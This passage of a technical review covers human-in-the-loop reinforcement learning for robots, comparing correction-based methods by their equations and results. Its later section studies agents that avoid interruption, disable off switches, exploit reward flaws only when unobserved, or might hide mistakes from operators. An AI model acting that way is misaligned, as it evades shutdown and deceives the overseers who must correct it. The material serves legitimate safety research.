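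The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the operator's own performance. Suppose the best possible score is 100, and the operator can recognise behaviour worth 95 but, with an awkward controller, can only produce behaviour worth 60. Ignoring the error terms, RLIF could fall up to 5 points short of the best score under these bounds, and DAgger up to 40. This compares worst cases, so it doesn't prove that RLIF outperforms DAgger on every task. RLIF's error term may also be larger, because it counts disagreement with both ways of acting.

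The proof assumes that the operator usually steps in when the robot's action is clearly worse by the reference standard. The simulated experiments made the same assumption. A program used a separately trained value function to compare the robot's action with the operator's, and stepped in 95% of the time when the robot's was worse by a set margin. The table shows the results with the least skilled simulated operators, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

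| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

A robot can far outperform the person supervising it when interventions have informed timing. The random-timing column shows how much performance depends on this timing, and RLIF's scores also fell when the value function used for judging was less accurate. Operators this bad at a task but this good at judging it may be rare. Still, the method worked when a real person supervised a real robot arm, which learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds of training.

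**Proxy value propagation (PVP)** also works without a task reward, but it uses the content of the correction as well as its timing. It comes from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. At each human-controlled step, the software records the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the robot would have taken. Training then pulls the value of the person's action towards $+1$ and the value of the overridden action towards $-1$:

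$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PV}} = \bigl(Q(s,a_h) - 1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s,a_n) + 1\bigr)^2$$

This loss expands to $Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2 - 2\,[Q(s,a_h) - Q(s,a_n)]$. The bracketed term widens the gap between the two actions' values, and the squared terms keep the values from growing without limit. A second loss uses ordinary bootstrapping, with every reward set to zero, to spread these values to steps where nobody intervened.

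PVP sets values directly because rewards would not work here. A reward of $-1$ for the overridden action would need a target based on the state that action led to, but the robot never carried it out. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that a reward of $+1$ for human-controlled steps prevented learning altogether, since the agent could collect more reward by continuing to behave badly. (The next section covers agents that learn to invite or avoid interruption.)

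PVP learned faster than a standard reinforcement learning method in four simulated environments, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) adapted PVP to real mobile robots and trained two from scratch in 15 minutes each, one to navigate safely and the other to follow a person.

PVP assigns a value of $+1$ to every human action, even a clumsy one. It can also overvalue the robot's last action before a takeover. In the next state, the highest-valued action is the person's, worth about 1, so the bootstrapped target for the robot's action is about $\gamma \times 1$. The robot's action therefore gets a high value even if it was the mistake that prompted the takeover.

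### Corrections as experience

HIL-SERL, the system compared with UniIntervene earlier, uses a task reward and makes no special assumption about the quality of a correction. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat a correction as a record of what happened when someone tried an action. An image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task looks complete and 0 otherwise. Training the classifier takes about 1,200 example images, which an operator can collect in five minutes.

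The critic and policy then minimise the usual losses for this kind of reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,\bar Q(s',a')\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\Bigr]$$

$\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which makes training more stable. $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and $\alpha$ sets how much that variety counts.

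The corrections affect training through two stores of data called replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning buffer holds the data from training. The software puts the robot's own steps only in the reinforcement learning buffer, but puts human-controlled steps in both. Each training batch takes half its samples from each buffer.

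This gives corrections extra weight without a separate weighting rule. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other buffer holds 30,000. Each step in the demonstration buffer is then ten times as likely to be drawn as a step in the other. A correction is in both buffers, so it is 11 times as likely to be drawn as one of the robot's own steps. The policy doesn't have to copy the correction, though. If another action leads to success sooner, the critic should come to value that action more.

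Luo and colleagues tested 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a car dashboard with two arms. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at every task, while the reported average success rate for HG-DAgger was 49.7%. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took six hours. The robots trained by reinforcement learning were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for HG-DAgger. This is expected because the discount makes a quicker success worth more.

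The 49.7% average includes two tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, for which the comparison policy learned from demonstrations alone. Without them, HG-DAgger's average is 54.2%. HIL-SERL also used no live corrections for the Jenga task, so its result there is not evidence that live corrections help.

A separate test shows that corrections mattered on some tasks. When Luo and colleagues trained the system with 200 demonstrations but no interventions, success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping. With neither demonstrations nor interventions, success was 0% on all three tasks.

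Operators made all of these interventions during initial training. The policies could not do the tasks at first, so operators intervened often, then less, until they no longer needed to. The experiments therefore show how quickly corrections can help a robot learn a new skill, not how well they repair a deployed robot. The finished policies did recover from some disturbances, such as someone forcing the gripper open, but Luo and colleagues give these as examples and report no success rates for them.

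**The reward for a rescued attempt can also raise the value of the mistake before the rescue.** Suppose the robot drives the mug towards the door, and the operator rescues it and completes the task 60 steps after the mistake. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 can give the mistaken action a value of about 0.55, only slightly below the 0.61 for a good action that would have finished the task in 50 steps. Without the operator, the mistaken action's value might have been zero. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long rescues that end in success, especially early in training, because these inflate the critic's values and can make training unstable.

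PACT, a method from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, corrects this inflation. A small network trained on demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed, and the software looks for a stretch before the takeover where progress fell. It then compares the critic's values for the robot's and the person's actions at the takeover state $s_h$, and lowers the targets in that stretch:

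$$A_{\text{cf}} = \max\bigl(Q(s_h,a^{\pi}) - Q(s_h,a^{\text{human}}),\,0\bigr), \qquad y_t^{\text{corr}} = y_t - \omega(t)\,A_{\text{cf}}$$

The weight $\omega(t)$ rises to 1 at the end of the stretch, so if the critic assigns 0.8 to the robot's action and 0.6 to the person's, the last target drops by 0.2 and earlier ones by less. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's action and away from the robot's action that it replaced.

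On five real tasks, average success was 82.5% with PACT and 58.0% with HIL-SERL, and people controlled 32.3% of steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. The largest gain was on assembly, from 10.0% to 62.5%. However, the correction to the critic can leave the values of both the person's action and the robot's far too high, because $A_{\text{cf}}$ is zero once the critic ranks the person's action above the robot's.

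### Corrections as a label

Large VLAs are hard to train with a policy loss like HIL-SERL's, partly because many of them generate movements in a way that gives no simple probability for each action. The robotics company Physical Intelligence avoided this problem in training its VLA $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) by turning reinforcement learning into labelled imitation. Its method, RECAP, trains the model on all the data, good and bad, with an extra text input that marks whether each action was better than usual. When the robot is running, the software always sets this input to "positive".

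Marking actions requires a way to determine which ones deserve the mark. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025), Physical Intelligence's own introduction to the method, describes an espresso-making robot that struggles to lock the coffee holder into the machine because it grasped the holder at a bad angle much earlier. Although the trouble appears only at the machine, it should be attributed to the grasp.

RECAP uses a value function to find such mistakes. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and the reward is

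$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. There is no discount, so in a successful attempt the return is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function doesn't bootstrap. It learns to predict the returns that actually followed, which it treats as a choice among 201 ranges of values:

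$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D}\Bigl[\sum_{o_t\in\tau} H\bigl(R_t^{B},\, p_\phi(V\mid o_t,\ell)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$R_t^B$ is the range containing the actual return, $\ell$ is the written instruction, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct range a high probability.

The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the value function predicted. After the model's initial training, RECAP measures it over $N = 50$ steps, or one second of movement:

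$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$. If the prediction has only fallen to 380, the advantage is $-30$.

The mark $I_t$ is positive when the advantage exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ for that task, generally set so that about 40% of the robot's new data qualifies. The policy then minimises

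$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell)\bigr]$$

so it learns to act both with and without the mark. In practice, the software leaves out the mark for 30% of training examples instead of choosing a value for $\alpha$.

For corrections, RECAP overrides this calculation and always makes the mark positive. A second of fumbling by the operator, with an advantage of $-30$, gets the same mark as a perfect rescue. For these steps, the mark shows only who acted, like TIDE's "human" label. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They say corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot new solutions, while practice improves speed and finer details.

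Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. This was post-training, on a model that had already learned each task from demonstrations. Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For the boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round of training but doubled by the end of the second. (Each round starts again from the pretrained model, a choice that the section on updating the agent covers.)

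These gains come from practice and corrections together. The espresso data contained 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections, and the varied laundry data contained 450 autonomous attempts and 287 with corrections. Amin and colleagues did not retrain on either task without the corrections, so how much the corrections contributed is unknown. On T-shirts and shorts, where the robot learned only from its own attempts, successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds. By then the robot was nearly as fast as its operators, who found it hard to give useful corrections.

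In a test that strictly required a folded shirt's collar to face up, RECAP reached 97% success after two rounds. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction attempts for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether corrections contributed to the result.

### Corrections as a hint for exploration

Q-OIL, from Teegavarapu and colleagues, assumes less about the operator. Because their participants' corrections were often mediocre, the method uses corrections to suggest where the agent should explore, while the task reward ultimately determines which behaviour it learns.

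It does this by adding a bonus $b$ to the reward for each human-controlled step. Two critics learn at the same time, and both bootstrap from the task critic, which never includes the bonus:

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,h + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, with a small additional pull towards copying the corrections:

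$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)}\bigl[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\bigr], \qquad \lambda \approx 0.1$$

A small example shows why one critic isn't enough. Let the discount be 0.9, the bonus 0.5 and the reward for success 1. The mug robot can choose a good action, after which one more action completes the task, so the good action is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. It can also choose a bad action, after which the operator makes a rescue step and one final action completes the task. By the task reward alone, the rescue step is worth 0.9 and the bad action $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the good action correctly has a higher value than the bad one.

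With a single critic, the bonus raises the value of the rescue step to $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$. The bad action bootstraps from that step, so its value rises to $0.9 \times 1.4 = 1.26$, and the robot now prefers it to the good action. With two critics, the optimistic value of the rescue step is still 1.4, which encourages the robot to try that step if it gets into the same trouble. But the bad action bootstraps from the task critic's value of 0.9, so its value stays at 0.81.

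| Action | Task reward only | One critic with bonus | Optimistic critic of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad action that prompts a rescue | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Rescue step | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

A smaller bonus would not make the single critic safe. In this example, the bad action has the higher value whenever $b$ is greater than $1-\gamma$. That threshold is 0.1 at the example's discount of 0.9, but only 0.01 at a discount of 0.99. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and a bonus of 0.025 in their main experiments. When they varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation, success stayed stable with two critics but fell with a single critic as the bonus grew.

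They expect the bonus to fade without adjustment. As the robot improves, human-controlled steps make up a smaller share of its data, and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic. This may happen slowly because old corrections stay in the replay buffer and keep their bonus.

Four people then supervised simulated robots on two tasks, with 8,000 training steps for one and 12,000 for the other. Q-OIL did better than all the alternatives tested, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in that many steps. In further simulations with an artificial operator, Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were poor, and HG-DAgger was competitive when they were perfect.

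One person supervised a real robot arm's training for up to 10,000 steps on each of three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Tests used 10 to 20 attempts per task. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than with other methods and almost 30% less human effort.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA on two tasks that use a pair of robot arms. The VLA stayed frozen, and a small residual network learned to adjust its movements. The comparison method used the same setup and also copied the corrections, but it did not include the bonus.

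| Task | Test attempts per method | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 50% | 0% | 18.1% against 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 70% | 30% | 10.7% against 23.8% |

The backpack gap of 15 successes to none is too large to be luck in the test attempts, but the coffee gap of seven to three could easily be chance. Each method also appears to have been trained only once per task, so how much a method's results vary between training runs is unknown.

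### What each method needs from the operator

The methods make different bets about which part of a correction to trust.

| Method | What it trusts | Task reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | The timing of the takeover | None | The operator steps in late or for reasons unrelated to the robot's mistakes |
| PVP | The person's action over the robot's | None | A poor correction gets the highest value |
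| HIL-SERL | The result of the attempt | Success or failure, from a classifier | A successful rescue hides the robot's mistake |
| RECAP | Every correction | Success or failure, from a person | The model learns clumsy corrections as good examples |
| Q-OIL | The rough direction of the correction | Success or failure | A misleading hint has little to offset it until the robot starts to succeed |

RLIF suits an attentive operator with an awkward controller, because its policy need not reproduce the operator's movements. RECAP fits a team of practised operators, but it marks every correction as good, which is riskier on robots that are hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to humanoid robots, assumes that interventions on such complex machines are a mixture of good and bad. HIL-SERL and Q-OIL can correct for a poor operator over time, but only if the reward is reliable.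 For example, if the reward classifier accepted a mug leaning against the rack, the robot would learn to leave it there.

The reward-free methods avoid that problem, but they can't distinguish a robot that has finished the task from one that hasn't finished but that nobody has stopped. RLIF gives both a reward of zero. PVP similarly assumes that steps without an intervention match what the person wants.

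Published results do not settle which method is best. HIL-SERL's developers reported 100% success on every task, but the comparison with PACT gave it 58.0%. On five other tasks, *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 0–16.7% for HIL-SERL, 5–86.7% for HG-DAgger and 91.7–100% for its own method. HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on every task. All the methods started from the same 20 demonstrations, so HIL-SERL's poor result isn't due to having fewer examples.

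Training time may explain part of the reversal. A robot can copy a correction at once, but a critic's values become a useful guide only after many attempts. ReF-HIL's policies reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, whereas the original HIL-SERL tasks took at least an hour. The tasks, the equipment and the skill of the people running each system also differed.

ReF-HIL speeds up the critic's learning with a separate value estimate learned from successful human experience. If the critic's value for a human-like action is below this estimate, training raises that value. The policy can search freely for better actions close to those people have taken, but training pulls it back if it moves further away.

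The researchers also tested making the policy keep copying within that range, by adding a lasting penalty for departing from human-like actions. On a two-cable routing task, interventions at first fell just as quickly with the penalty as without it. After about 70 minutes, however, the policy succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern fits the other evidence that copying helps a robot through its early attempts and then limits it once its critic can find better actions.

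## How interventions can distort what the agent learns

When training data includes interventions, its rewards depend partly on the operator. A robot can then learn to avoid places where people step in, even when its work is there. It can also learn to provoke interventions if help brings reward, or to depend on help by choosing risky movements from which an operator has always rescued it. Ordinary value learning can produce all of these behaviors without the robot knowing that an operator exists.

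### The robot that stops going outside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time spent on the way out, a trip outside yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even though carrying boxes is the more important job and the reward function is correct.

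Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. The policy that runs is

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

This has the same form as the gate equation in the first section, with $g = \theta_t I(s)$. $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ triggers an interruption, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the robot does during one, such as standing still. The factor $\theta_t$ is the chance that the stop button works when pressed.

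An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule, some schedule of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 makes its own policy $\pi$ approach the best policy for the task without interruptions. For example, the warehouse robot should still head outside after any number of rainy days, as if nobody would stop it again.

Maximising reward alone doesn't produce this property. Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which one route earns a reward of 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator interrupts, and another earns 0.9 per step with no interruptions. With a discount of 0.5, the first route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if interruptions occur at least half the time. The second is always worth 1.8, so an agent that takes interruptions into account will give up some reward at every step to avoid them.

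### One update of each algorithm

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table with a value for every action in every state. After each step, both move the value of the last action towards a target, by a fraction $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

In Q-learning, $a'$ is the action with the highest value in the next state, whereas in Sarsa it is the action the robot carries out there.

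Suppose the warehouse robot does one job per episode. Sorting earns 0.6. Going outside earns nothing in itself, but the robot can then carry a box for a reward of 1, or shut down for a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going outside is worth 0.9, and the robot has already learned all these values. Today it goes outside, it rains, and the operator shuts it down. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the updates are:

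| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Target | New value of going outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Carry a box, the best available | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| Sarsa | Shut down, the one carried out | 0 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54 |

After one rainy day, Sarsa values going outside less than sorting. Dry days raise the value again, but if it rains half the time, the value averages 0.45. Q-learning also learns from the shutdown that shutting down outside earns nothing, but this doesn't lower the value of going there.

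Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. Their slightly modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because its update draws the next action $a'$ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action taken under interruption. In this example, $a'$ would normally be "carry a box", which gives the same update as Q-learning.

### What the guarantee requires

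The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its random exploration must fade so that, in the limit, it chooses the best action it knows. An interruption that always works would prevent the agent from trying every action, so it would never learn the value of its own action in the state where it is interrupted.

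One schedule that satisfies the conditions depends on $n$, the number of visits to a state so far:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a random action, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are $m$ actions, the chance of trying any particular action on a given visit is at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying that action. If both terms shrank in proportion to $1/n$, the sum would be of $1/n^2$, which stays finite, and the agent might permanently stop trying the action.

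With $c' = 1$, the stop button fails 10% of the time at the hundredth visit to a state and 1% of the time at the ten-thousandth. Few operators would accept those failure rates in an emergency stop. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite training, so it doesn't bound the bias after a thousand attempts.

Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. An agent can therefore be very good at learning without resisting shutdown. They leave planned interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m., as an open problem. In these cases the agent should take the interruption into account, for example by first putting down a mug it is carrying.

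### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to any process that changes an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem plus $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. $P_A$ can represent a damaged motor or, because it depends on the whole policy, a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

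An agent can avoid modification by steering towards states where it is less likely, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor lets it through. Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's response depends on what it optimises:

| What the algorithm optimises | Example | Steers away from modification | Adjusts its policy to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
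| Total reward of whole attempts | Evolution strategies, which keep the best of many policy variants | Yes | Yes |
| Value, assuming the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value, assuming the policy's own next action | Virtual Sarsa, equivalent to Safe Sarsa | No | No |
| Value, using the next action carried out | Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best for the agent if its actions were not modified, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Standard Sarsa's objective sometimes has no solution. Earlier researchers had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about another one ("off-policy"). That explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

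In their first experiment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each. Before a real attempt, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, which costs 3 points. Over 100 training runs per algorithm, the results never varied:

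- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them.
- Standard Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody checks, and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies found the policy with the most reward, which behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

Although the first result earns the least, Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably the safest because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

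Two more tests use small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the freezing. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), reaching the goal scores 42 without the detour and 38 with it. In the original version, a frozen agent loses a point per step and ends at −100, so skipping the button scores −29 on average. Standard Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't.

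In the other grid world, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, which then makes most of its movements random. The algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that disregards operators' interventions when it learns also disregards damage to itself. If the software of a mug robot trained this way treated slips caused by ruined gripper pads as modified actions, the robot wouldn't learn to avoid the movement that ruins them. The designers can prevent this by recording the action the robot chose when damage alters its movement, and the action carried out when a human takes control.

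### From tables to neural networks

Leike and colleagues had already run the off-switch task with two neural-network agents, training each 20 times and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, did not press it, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on two details of the software. First, it had to learn from the action carried out, not the one it had proposed. In the warehouse example, recording "carry a box" during a shutdown would lead Q-learning to estimate that carrying a box is rewarded only half the time, and the value of going outside would fall to 0.45, as with Sarsa. Second, the target had to look only one step ahead. A three-step target includes actions the agent actually took, and with one Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky in the whisky task. RECAP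 measures an action's advantage over 50 steps and trains its value function on observed returns, so by this reasoning its estimates include the effects of future rescues.

The theory is much less complete for methods like A2C, which follow the gradient of the reward. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple method of this kind, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions where the supervisor tended to replace good choices with bad ones. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other algorithms and earned the least reward, and they left the explanation to later work.

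Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, deal with one part of this problem in simulated drones. During a takeover, their policy keeps proposing actions that the drone doesn't carry out. If the pilot's manoeuvre went well, an ordinary update would make the overridden proposal more likely. Their training therefore sets the policy's credit to zero for those steps:

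$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases} \hat A_t & \text{if the policy is in control} \\ 0 & \text{if someone else is}\end{cases}$$

The critic still learns from the whole flight, so a state that often leads to takeovers can gain or lose value. The drones couldn't exploit this during training, because the takeovers came at random times.

A takeover can also harm a policy that has stopped learning, if the policy has a memory. The drone's network keeps updating its memory while someone else is steering, so the memory may end up in a state that the policy's own flying would not produce. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, collisions rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory at handback was worse, because it also erased the locations of the other aircraft. The solution was to give the network a signal when someone had overridden it,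 along with the action it had proposed. In the best case, this cut collisions after handback by 74%. In tests with one human operator and 40 interrupted flights per design, the share of flights that failed but would have succeeded without the interruption fell from about 65% to 21–25%.

**Scarce data may be the bigger problem for robots.** HIL-SERL trains its critic using next actions drawn from the robot's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, so in the limit takeovers should not affect the values it learns. With limited data, though, a rescue can still inflate the estimated value of the mistake before it. If the operator always steps in when the mug nears the dishwasher door, the robot never sees what its own next action would have led to, and the network's estimate has to come from similar data, most of it from successful rescues. Even a correct Q-learning value is accurate only if the robot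 performs the rescue itself. Until it can, it will head for the door with too high a value estimate and depend on the operator to step in.

*ROVE* shows a related effect on a humanoid robot wiping a board. A critic trained on the average outcome of mixed data gave noisy values that did little to separate a failing stretch from a recovery. But a critic trained without the human recordings gave too high a value to a half-wiped board. Each comparison shows only one attempt.

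### Fewer mistakes or fewer witnesses

Safe interruptibility offers no protection when the agent is penalized for the intervention itself. RLIF includes this penalty in the reward so that its critic learns to avoid takeovers as it would any other loss. According to Luo and colleagues in *ReF-HIL*, robots trained with other current methods choose conservative actions to make an intervention less likely.

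If a robot makes $M$ mistakes and the operator notices a share $d$ of them, the robot receives about $M \times d$ penalties. If it makes ten mistakes and the operator notices 80%, it receives about 8 penalties. The robot can halve that number by making five mistakes or by making the same ten where the operator notices only 40%, and either change brings the same reward.

The evidence from RLIF is encouraging: in Luo and colleagues' simulated pen-turning task, interventions became rarer as success rose. But the simulated supervisor checked every step, so the robot had no chance to make mistakes unnoticed. The real robot's high success rates on peg insertion and cloth unfolding are stronger evidence, because success at those tasks doesn't depend on whether the operator objected.

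Researchers have observed the bad kind in games. Leike and colleagues built a grid world whose shortest route crosses a tile that loses the agent 30 points when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent, even though Rainbow had left the off switch alone in another test. The Road Runner agent that found a corner its Blocker didn't recognise is another example, though it went there for the game's score, not to avoid a penalty for being blocked. There is less direct evidence of provocation. The clearest case is the preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which rewarding the agent for human-controlled steps prevented learning.

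Tests on language models so far provide little evidence about whether training teaches agents to avoid intervention. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 text versions of the same grid worlds without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored almost perfectly on the off-switch task's safety measure, but only because it mistook the freezing tile for an object to collect and walked into it. In the supervisor task, all four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on four of the tasks, including the supervisor task but not the off-switch task. The gap between visible reward and intended behaviour widened after this training.

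Robots that learn from a penalty on takeovers might learn to hide their mistakes, but this is still only a prediction. People tend to step in when progress stalls, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's actions were about as close to the best available in states where people took over as in states where they didn't. A robot could therefore avoid some penalties by moving steadily and visibly towards the wrong result. Interventions could then become less frequent while the mistakes continued, so someone has to check the finished work, including attempts in which the operator saw no reason to step in.

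## Updating the agent as conditions keep changing

After an operator rescues the mug, the developers have to decide whether to change the policy. They can freeze it and rely on rescues, let it keep learning while it works, or retrain it when conditions change.

### Freezing, continuing or retraining

Freezing costs nothing in training and can't damage what the robot already does well, so it suits disturbances that will soon pass. Suppose retraining and testing take $U$ minutes of staff time, a rescue takes $c$ minutes, and the new conditions cause $n$ extra rescues per day. If the update works, it pays for itself only when the conditions last longer than

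$$D = \frac{U}{c\,n}$$

days. With an eight-hour update, two-minute rescues and five extra rescues per day, that is 48 days. A red lamp put up for a party isn't worth an update, but a new dishwasher probably is.

It is harder to tell which kind of change has happened. If a change raises the robot's failure rate from 5% to 50%, three failures in a row become a thousand times more likely. But a lamp left on for one evening can cause the same three failures, so failures on separate days are better evidence of a lasting change. If other robots start failing too, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a new design of mug, than worn gripper pads on one robot. These are rules of thumb that no experiments seem to have tested.

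Wang and colleagues' fleet of 16 robots improved from an average score of 88% to 95% during four hours of deployment, which is evidence that robots benefit from learning as they work. There is much less evidence that updates must be continuous. In the TIDE experiments described earlier, training during a session and training just after it gave similar results. Retraining in rounds may therefore work almost as well, and it leaves time to test each version.

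### How a few corrections can erase older skills

A neural network uses many of the same weights in every situation, so training it to lift mugs higher can also change how it handles plates. When new training destroys older skills, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation for the damage. If training changes the weights $\theta$ by $\Delta$, the loss on the old tasks becomes roughly

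$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

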